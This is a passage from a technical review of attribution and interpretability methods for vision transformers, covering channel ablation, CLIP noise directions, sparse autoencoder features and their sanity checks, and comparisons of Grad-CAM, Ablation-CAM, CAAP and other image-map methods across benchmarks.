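Take the readout $y = h_1 + h_2$ and a token with $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$. Setting each channel to zero in turn gives scores of 3 and 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the channels become

$$u = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The readout is now $y = \sqrt2\,u$ and still gives 4, but $u$ scores 4 and $v$ scores 0. The token contains the same information as before, and a linear probe trained on either version could do equally well.

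The effect grows with the number of channels. Suppose the output depends on one direction with equal weight on all 768 channels, and the token's activation vector lies along that direction. Removing any single channel lowers the output by 1/768, or 0.13%, so all channels get the same near-zero score, even though removing the whole direction lowers the output to zero.

To remove a direction, the analyst replaces the token $h$ with $h - (v\cdot h - r)\,v$, where $v$ is now a vector of length 1 and $r$ is the baseline for the token's component along it. The gradient estimate is $(v\cdot g)(v\cdot h - r)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the token. With a baseline of zero, the estimates for any full set of perpendicular directions add up to $g\cdot h$, so the choice of axes changes how this total is divided but not the total itself.

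Trained encoders have some unusual single channels, such as those with massive activations, so a channel ranking isn't arbitrary. But the analyst should have a reason to expect the information of interest to lie along the channel axes.

### Noise directions in CLIP

One way to choose directions is by how much the encoder's output varies along them. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) did this for CLIP and SigLIP, a similar family of models, using the final embeddings, which the models use to compare images with captions. They computed one covariance matrix from a million captions and another from about 1.45 million images, then averaged the two. The eigenvectors of the average are perpendicular directions, each with a known share of the total variance. The variance dropped sharply below a share of about $10^{-3.6}$ (0.025%) per direction,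 and they called the directions below that threshold noise.

They then set the embedding's components along the noise directions to zero and classified ImageNet photographs. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions "from the original basis", which appears to mean single embedding channels, and repeated this 500 times. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among the model's top five predictions.

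| Model | Embedding channels | Noise directions | Original | Noise removed | Random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 14 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 21 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 164 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 768 | 118 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 768 | 185 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
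| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 405 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

In the largest model, removing 40% of the dimensions lowered performance by 0.6 points when they were noise directions and by 5.1 points when they were random. Ranking single channels would not reveal this, because the noise directions mix channels and there may be no single channel that can be removed without harm.

However, removing random channels is a weak control. The 164 noise directions of CLIP ViT-L/14 hold at most 4.1% of the variance, whereas 164 random channels hold 21% on average. Removing the random channels therefore changes the embeddings far more and should do some extra damage. A harder test would remove other directions with the same total variance as the noise directions.

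A low-variance direction can still be important, because a direction can look like noise when the reference images rarely use it. The images with the largest noise components were mostly placeholders for missing pictures. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues computed the image covariance from ImageNet alone, images related to Marvel films stood out instead, possibly because ImageNet is older than the films.

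### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A token with 768 channels has at most 768 perpendicular directions. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, under which networks store more features than that in overlapping directions. This works if only a few features are active at once, since they then seldom interfere with one another. The hypothesis would also explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows such units in CLIP, alongside autoencoder features that respond to blond hair, to land or water backgrounds, or to text in an image.

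A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions. A common version, TopK, computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

where $x$ is a token and $z$ holds the activations of several thousand features or more. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Whatever remains is the reconstruction error, $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$.

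To ablate feature $j$, the analyst subtracts its contribution from the original token and reruns the later layers:

$$x_{-j} = x - (z_j - r_j)\,d_j.$$

The gradient estimate of the effect is $(z_j - r_j)\,(d_j\cdot g)$. With a baseline of $r_j = 0$, every inactive feature scores zero, so the list for one image can be short. The active features still need scores, because some may hardly affect the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) makes this point for language models and ranks features by gradients of the output instead of by activation alone.

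Subtracting feature $j$ from the original token leaves the error $\epsilon$ in place. If the analyst instead feeds the later layers a reconstruction without feature $j$, the change in output also includes the effect of losing the error. For example, if dropping the error changes the output by 2 and dropping the feature changes it by 0.5, the score could be 2.5. Šula cites an experiment in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

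### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies this approach to every layer of three encoders: DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT-B/16 trained on labels. It treats the reconstruction error as a separate unit and ranks it alongside the features. In one example, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the error seemed to contribute a good deal to the next layer's features at two depths.

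The score measures how feature $u$ in one layer affects the output through feature $d$ in the next:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u').$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the chosen class minus the average logit, $u'$ is the feature's median activation, and both features are averages over all tokens. The selection starts in the final layer with the features that affect $m$ most. In each earlier layer, it takes the features with the strongest total connections to those already selected.

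The derivatives are computed with *LibraGrad*, because LayerNorm and attention can distort ordinary ones. LibraGrad cuts some paths in the backward pass and rescales others, without changing the forward pass, so that the contributions of the inputs and biases add up exactly to the output. The residual replacement model extends LibraGrad to autoencoder features by treating the standard deviation that rescales the autoencoder's input as a constant. It leaves out the biases' contributions, which reflect interactions between features.

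To test a selection $C$, the researchers measured its faithfulness,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the output with only the selected units kept and $m(\varnothing)$ is the output with none kept. They averaged $F$ over selections of many sizes, from none of the units to all of them, on 1,500 ImageNet images. The table compares features with neurons, which here appear to be the residual channels.

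| Units | Selected by | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Chance | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons | Ordinary gradient | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Neurons | Corrected gradient | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features | Chance | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features | Ordinary gradient | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features | Corrected gradient | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Selecting neurons by the ordinary gradient was hardly better than chance, which is a reason for caution about ranking residual channels that way. However, the test removes most of the neurons in every layer at once, which is much harsher than removing one channel, so a low figure may partly reflect a badly disturbed encoder. The correction helped a great deal in the supervised ViT but added only two points for neurons in CLIP.

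Features did better than neurons under every gradient method. Sparsity explains part of the gap. Most features are inactive on a given image, so dropping them changes little, whereas nearly every neuron's value matters for reconstructing the token.

Direct ablation gives more practical evidence. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the supervised ViT relied on it. The researchers used a single image per class to find one such misleading feature for each of seven classes, then ablated it. The model became better at telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

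### Naming the features

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active, but attention may have brought the relevant information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features in CLIP back to the image patches that caused their activation, which often differed from the patches where the features were active. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" described it better.

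*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) offers a quick test of whether a feature depends on local detail or on the whole image. The test crops the same picture twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch, and compares where the feature is active in the shared area. A feature tied to local detail stays in place, while one that draws on the whole image may jump to another patch. A single patch is a poor basis for labelling features that draw on the whole image.

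### Feature-gradient gating

Feature scores can also change an image map. Šula's method starts with TransMM, which makes maps from attention weights and their gradients, and adjusts the attention to each patch using autoencoder features. The score of patch $t$ is the sum of gradient times activation over its features:

$$s_t = \sum_j (d_j\cdot g_t)\,z_{t,j} = g_t\cdot\sum_j z_{t,j}\,d_j = g_t\cdot\hat{x}_t.$$

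Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the reconstruction without its bias. A patch with a typical score keeps its attention weight. At a common setting, an unusually high score multiplies the weight by up to 10, and an unusually low score multiplies it by as little as 0.1.

The identity shows that the individual features affect the patch score only through the reconstruction. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* compares this score with a "direct" score, $g_t\cdot x_t$, which needs no autoencoder. The two scores differ only by the dot product of the gradient and the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder can improve the map only if leaving out the error helps. The autoencoder also provides a list of feature contributions to each patch score, which the direct version can't.

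Šula tested the method against plain TransMM and against a version with the decoder's columns shuffled, so that each activation multiplies the wrong direction. Šula replaced random sets of 20 patches with the image's mean value and correlated the change in the logit with the sum of the patches' scores.

| Images | Plain TransMM | With features | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
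| Endoscopy | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The gains over TransMM are consistent, and using activations alone or gradients alone gave smaller gains or none in most tests. Šula concludes from the shuffled version that the meaning of the features matters. The identity allows a simpler explanation. Shuffling the columns ruins the reconstruction, so the score becomes the gradient times a vector unrelated to the token. The real features would then perform better even if none of them had a clear meaning. These results don't include a comparison with the direct version, which would isolate the autoencoder's contribution.

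The sparse autoencoders in the related paper also activate many features per token. On chest X-rays, the average ranged from 1,036 to 2,281 depending on the layer, so a full list of active features is longer than a list of the token's 768 channels.

### Partly random autoencoders

A more basic objection is that the encoder itself may not use these features as units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK, the type used in the residual replacement model, recovered 43%.

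They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. The table gives results for one design with about 160 active features per token. The probe score is the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single feature, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

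| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Feature directions held near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Feature directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated ratings of how well a short description predicts a feature's activity were also close, at 0.90 for the trained version and 0.88 for the one held near random. Across the designs, layers and models tested, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. But many of the gaps were small, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

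Korznikov and colleagues tested whether features carry meaning in groups even if single features don't. When they gave the probe five features instead of one, the best partly random sparse autoencoders still came within 3% to 8% of the trained ones. They describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

The evidence for vision is thinner. The researchers compared trained and random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP by inspecting the images that activated each feature. Some trained features in two layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. The high faithfulness of the residual replacement model is also inconclusive, because its random control selects random features from a trained autoencoder. A stronger control would train an autoencoder with fixed random directions and repeat the whole test. Unlike a shuffled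 decoder, this autoencoder could still reconstruct the tokens reasonably well.

Ablation scores for features remain valid despite this objection, because subtracting a direction from a token has a real effect on the output, wherever the direction came from. But the encoder itself may not use that direction as a unit. To check, an analyst can train a second autoencoder from a different random start and look for the same top features, matching them by the cosine similarity of their directions. A feature that doesn't reappear may be a product of one training run, even if ablating it has a large effect.

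## From channel scores to image maps, compared with other attribution methods

An analyst can turn a channel ranking into a map of where the evidence lies by combining each channel's score with the locations where the channel is active. Class activation mapping (CAM), a family of methods developed for convolutional networks, does this with a weighted sum. The same sum works on a vision transformer's patch tokens, as long as they can still affect the output.

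### Building the map

The analyst leaves out [CLS] and puts the 196 patch tokens of ViT-B/16 back in their places on the 14 × 14 grid. Every channel $k$ then has a small image of its own, $A^k$, which holds its value at each patch. The map is

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k} \alpha_k A^k\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the channel's weight and ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains. Enlarging $M$ to the size of the photograph gives the familiar heat map. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on such methods. Most of the methods differ in how they compute the weights, which layer they use and how their inventors test the result.

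Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023), in *Feature Activation Map*, give the formulas for the two choices that correspond to gradients and removal:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^k}, \qquad \alpha_k^{\text{Ablation-CAM}} = \frac{y-y_{-k}}{y}.$$

Here $y$ is the class score, $Z$ is the number of grid positions, and $y_{-k}$ is the score after setting the whole grid $A^k$ to zero.

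Ablation-CAM's weight for each channel is its zero-ablation score divided by the logit $y$. Since $y$ is the same for all channels, sorting by weight gives the same order as sorting by ablation score when $y$ is positive, and the reverse order when $y$ is negative.

Grad-CAM's weight is an average derivative and doesn't include the channel's value, which enters only when the weight multiplies the grid. Ranking channels by this weight therefore has the same faults as ranking them by saliency, and gradient times activation remains the better estimate of the effect of zero ablation.

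The two maps can differ even when the readout is linear. Suppose a readout averages each of three channels over four patches and computes $y = 2\bar{P} + \bar{Q} + \bar{R}$.

| Channel | Values at patches 1 to 4 | Grad-CAM weight | Ablation-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| R | 0, 0, 0, −4 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The class score is 2. Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is (2.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75), which is exactly what each patch contributes to the score. The Ablation-CAM map is (4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5). It marks patch 4 as the second-strongest evidence for the class, although that patch lowers the score. This happens because zeroing channel R raises the score, which gives R a negative weight, and multiplying that weight by R's negative activation at patch 4 gives a positive value.

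The ablation scores of 2, 1 and −1 are correct, so the error comes only from how the map uses them. This error doesn't occur in convolutional networks whose feature maps come out of a ReLU, because those values are never negative, but a transformer's channels can have positive or negative values. Even when the values are positive, Ablation-CAM counts a channel's size twice, once in the weight and once in the grid.

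### Why the last layer fails when the readout uses only [CLS]

If a classifier uses only the final [CLS] token, the final patch tokens don't affect the output. Their gradients are zero, so all Grad-CAM weights are zero. Removing their channels doesn't change the output, so all Ablation-CAM weights are zero too, and both maps are blank.

Patch tokens can last affect a [CLS] readout in the final block's attention layer, where [CLS] uses their keys and values. *Does Explainability Transfer?* therefore takes ViT-B/16's grids from the LayerNorm just before that layer. If the readout averages the patch tokens, or a robot policy takes all of them as input, the grids can come from the final layer.

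This also means that a channel ranking and a map may have to come from different layers. DReX, the model of image complexity, uses the 384 channels of the final [CLS] token, which has no position in the image. Weighting the final patch grids by those channel scores would produce a map of tokens that DReX discards. To map the evidence, an analyst would have to differentiate the predicted complexity with respect to patch tokens at an earlier layer, which gives a new set of channel weights.

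### Other ways to make an image map

Attention rollout ignores channels and follows the attention weights. If $P_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, rollout computes

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

where the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream. The [CLS] row of the final matrix is the map. The formula contains no class score, so the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". It also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. A patch that receives a lot of attention counts as important even if the information it supplies has no effect on the answer.

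AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. LRP passes the class score back through the layers as relevance. Where an attention head multiplies attention weights by values, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each. It replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the current inputs. Every channel of every token receives a share of the relevance, so the same backward pass can supply both channel scores and an image map. The published rules cover only standard attention, so many newer designs need their own rules.

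*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) differentiates a class score with respect to the attention weights. It drops negative derivatives and averages the rest over heads, tokens and layers, so a patch ranks high if more attention to it would raise the score. Each layer's score comes from applying the classifier to the average of that layer's tokens. This is a weakness because an ordinary classifier is not trained on such averages.

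LeGrad produces image maps but gives no channel scores. On OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, its maps had an average overlap of 58.7% with the true outlines of objects, compared with 44.5% for Grad-CAM and 40.6% for rollout. LeGrad processed 96 images per second, almost as many as Grad-CAM's 108.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, split the derivative of each layer into two parts. They write a layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation that itself depends on the input, such as averaging tokens with the current attention weights. By the product rule,

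$$dF = L(X)\,dX + \bigl(dL(X)\bigr)X.$$

DAVE keeps the first term and drops the second, which describes how the operation itself would change. For example, GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1. At $x = -1$ the gate is 0.159, so the gate times the input is −0.159, which is exactly how much GELU's output changes when the input goes from 0 to −1. The full derivative there is −0.083, so gradient times activation gives +0.083, which has the wrong sign. Over a whole network DAVE's match is not exact, because removing part of an image also changes the attention weights and LayerNorm divisors that DAVE holds fixed.

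Wróbel and colleagues then average the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, which suppresses grid patterns but takes about 50 times as much computation as computing one gradient. On one localisation measure, DAVE scored 60.2% on ViT-B/16, against 58.4% for AttnLRP and 47.7% for LeGrad. LeGrad scored higher than DAVE on another measure, the share of the map inside the object's bounding box, with 80.1% against 78.6%.

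Occlusion and RISE change only the image and treat the model as a black box. Occlusion slides a grey square across the picture and records how far the class probability falls at each position. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability it leaves:

$$M = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot m_i)\,m_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 where the picture remains visible and 0 elsewhere. RISE is the pixel counterpart of removing random subsets of channels. Neither of the methods that hide part of the picture can rank channels, because hiding part of it changes all the channels at once.

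*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAAP, which scores image patches by changing patch tokens inside the encoder. CAAP runs the model on a blank white image and, in the first two-thirds of the layers, replaces the activations of one patch and its eight neighbours with those from the real photograph. The resulting class score is the central patch's score. Izadi and colleagues leave out the last third of the layers because patch tokens there contain too much information about the surrounding scene. Giving each patch its own copy of [CLS] lets the model score all patches in one pass.

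CAAP measures how much a patch can support with little else in the picture, whereas ablation measures how much is lost when the patch is removed. If two patches carry the same evidence, both can score high under CAAP and near zero under ablation. Copying a patch without its neighbours gave the worst maps, while the colour of the blank image made little difference.

The following table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve on ImageNet, in percentage points, for large models. Higher is better. ViT-CX masks the image with patterns from the patch tokens.

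| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |
| RISE | 16.3 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 12.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| ViT-CX | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| Gradient method with LibraGrad's correction | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

On ViT-L/16, most of CAAP's lead in the insertion and deletion test came from deletion, where it scored 42.7 and the next-best method scored 48.6 (lower is better), even though CAAP itself works by inserting patches. It replaces all the channels of a patch together, so it doesn't rank individual channels either.

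### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It applies 13 methods to eight networks, always using the same 1,000 ImageNet images and explaining the predicted class. The 13 methods do not include Ablation-CAM.

Two of its measures concern location. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the object's bounding box. The objects are large and central, so a random point succeeds about 61% of the time. The dense-mask measure, computed for only six methods, is the share of the map inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18. To measure stability, the researchers altered each image slightly and recorded the largest change in its map, so a lower score is better.

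The results for ViT-B/16 are below. Times are averages over all networks on which a method runs.

| Method | Pointing game | Dense mask | Change in map | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 | 32 ms |
| Input times gradient | 0.64 | 0.31 | 3.29 | 22 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | – | 1.11 | 480 ms |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | – | 1.42 | 33 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 21 ms |
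| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 | 16.41 | 40 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 | 27 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 | 24 ms |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 | 41 ms |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 | 57 ms |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | – | 1.00 | 11,011 ms |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 | 670 ms |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.68 | 1,488 ms |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. GradientSHAP is a randomised variant of integrated gradients. LIME hides regions of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of gradients with a weighted average, using weights that contain second and third derivatives.

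Grad-CAM localises best here by both measures, and saliency does hardly better than a random point in the pointing game. Measured against the dense mask, however, 44% of Grad-CAM's map still lies outside the object. SmoothGrad computes several gradients but took less time than a single gradient, so small differences in speed among the fast methods mean little, though occlusion really is slower than all of them.

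Stability scores are easy to misread. Rollout's maps hardly change, but they are nearly flat, and a map that never changed would get a perfect score. A few extreme cases can also distort an average. When the researchers reran Grad-CAM++ on 100 images, the median change on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, the mean was 18.1 and the largest was 523. They attribute the extreme values to a denominator in the Grad-CAM++ formula that can come close to zero when every patch interacts with every other. Grad-CAM's average change on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the rerun, which used a different implementation. A published stability score may therefore depend as much on the code and the exact layer as on the method.

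The ranking of the methods differs considerably between networks. In the pointing game, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 means the same order in every network and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. The next table shows how Grad-CAM's results vary.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, dense mask | VarGrad, dense mask | Grad-CAM, change in map |
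|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 1.70 |

On Swin-B, a map with a perfect pointing score has barely half its weight on the object. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's pointing score is no better than chance. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that has no softmax and needs less compute, and the researchers found that its final features were much flatter across the image than Swin-B's. A weighted sum of flat channel grids has no clear peak over the object. An analyst with an unusual encoder can check for flat features by plotting a few channel grids before making any maps.

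The two location measures don't test whether a map shows what mattered to the model. If a model labels an image "husky" because of the snow, a correct map highlights the snow and scores badly on both. The benchmark also includes two measures of faithfulness, but neither clearly separated the methods. Average scores on the first lay between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method and network, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). On the second, the difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.055).

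### Deletion, insertion and the choice of reference image

*Learn to Rank*, from April 2026, measures faithfulness with pixel deletion and insertion curves. It replaces missing pixels with those from one of three reference images: black, the average ImageNet colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. The table shows results for the predicted class on ViT-B/16, over 50,000 images. The deletion and insertion columns give averages over the three references, and the next three columns give insertion minus deletion for each reference.

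| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Black | Mean colour | Blurred | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.493 | 0.518 | 0.571 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.504 | 0.016 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 13.645 |
| Bidirectional attention | 0.160 | 0.596 | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.455 | 0.254 |
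| Transition attention | 0.165 | 0.583 | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.438 | 0.254 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.380 | 0.401 | 0.419 | 0.006 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.378 | 0.399 | 0.412 | 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.227 | 0.014 |

AHA, the study's own method, is a network that learns to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. TIS removes subsets of patch tokens. For each image, MDA searches for the patch order that does best on such tests. The two attention methods combine attention weights with gradients.

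The methods rank in the same order on insertion minus deletion for all three reference images, although the values rise from black to blurred. Rankings on other measures depend more on the reference. On insertion alone, MDA scores higher than unrefined AHA with a black or mean-coloured reference, but lower with a blurred one. Another measure is how far the class score drops when the image is multiplied by its map. TIS does best on it with black and blurred references, and ViT-CX does best with the mean colour, so the top method in an evaluation with a single reference could depend on which one is used.

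Changing the whole protocol has a larger effect. *Learn to Rank* also reports a test on 5,000 images that the model classifies with high confidence, using a black reference for deletion and a blurred one for insertion. In this test, MDA overtakes TIS, 0.624 to 0.565, and Grad-CAM rises to 0.496, just above ViT-CX at 0.486. Both the images and the references changed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the differences.

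Grad-CAM therefore ranks first of 13 in the pointing game, last of ten here, and third of 11 on ViT-L/16 in the tests by Izadi and colleagues. These rankings conflict partly because the tests measure different things, since a smooth blob over the object can do well in the pointing game without ranking pixels correctly. But the last two results conflict even though they use the same kind of curve. Those two studies differ in model size, images, reference and implementation, and no experiment varies these one at a time. For this reason, Eshghi and colleagues do not combine scores from incompatible protocols.

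### Ablation-CAM has hardly been tested on transformers

None of these comparisons includes Ablation-CAM on a vision transformer, and published results for that combination are hard to find. The closest evidence is a test in *Learn to Rank* on ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network with some design features taken from transformers.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Black | Mean colour | Blurred | Seconds per map |
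|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.357 | 0.354 | 0.345 | 0.004 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.334 | 0.589 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.244 | 0.742 |

Ablation-CAM did worse with every reference and took about 185 times as long. This doesn't show that gradients rank ConvNeXt's channels better than removal does, because Ablation-CAM could produce a worse map from a more accurate ranking. It counts the size of each channel twice, and its map can also get signs wrong because ConvNeXt's final features can be negative. ConvNeXt averages its final grids over all positions, so a channel has the same derivative at every position, and Grad-CAM's map is a first-order estimate of what each position contributes. HiResCAM, a related method that multiplies derivative and activation separately at each position, should therefore match Grad-CAM here, and it got almost identical scores in the same test.

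The missing experiment would be practical on ViT-B/16. An analyst would zero each of the 768 channels in turn in the patch tokens just before the last attention layer, rerunning the final block each time. This takes about as much compute as 64 full forward passes per image, or about a third of a second at the speed Yu and Wu report for DeiT-B. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the map depends on constant channel values.

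### What a good map implies about the channels

For one image, the map before ReLU consists of 196 numbers computed from 768 weights, so the weights can change in at least 572 independent directions without altering the map. For example, if two channels have the same grid, moving all the weight from one to the other changes the ranking but not the map. A high score for Grad-CAM is therefore weak evidence that its weights rank the channels correctly.

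A bad map is equally weak evidence against a ranking, because attention may have moved the relevant information away from the pixels it came from.

Map tests could be more informative about channels if they included a control. The analyst would shuffle the weights among the channels, build new maps and repeat the test. If the shuffled maps did nearly as well, most of the score would come from the grids themselves. gScoreCAM had a similar result on ImageNet-v2, where random channels did almost as well as selected ones. None of the comparisons in this section reports such a control for a vision transformer.
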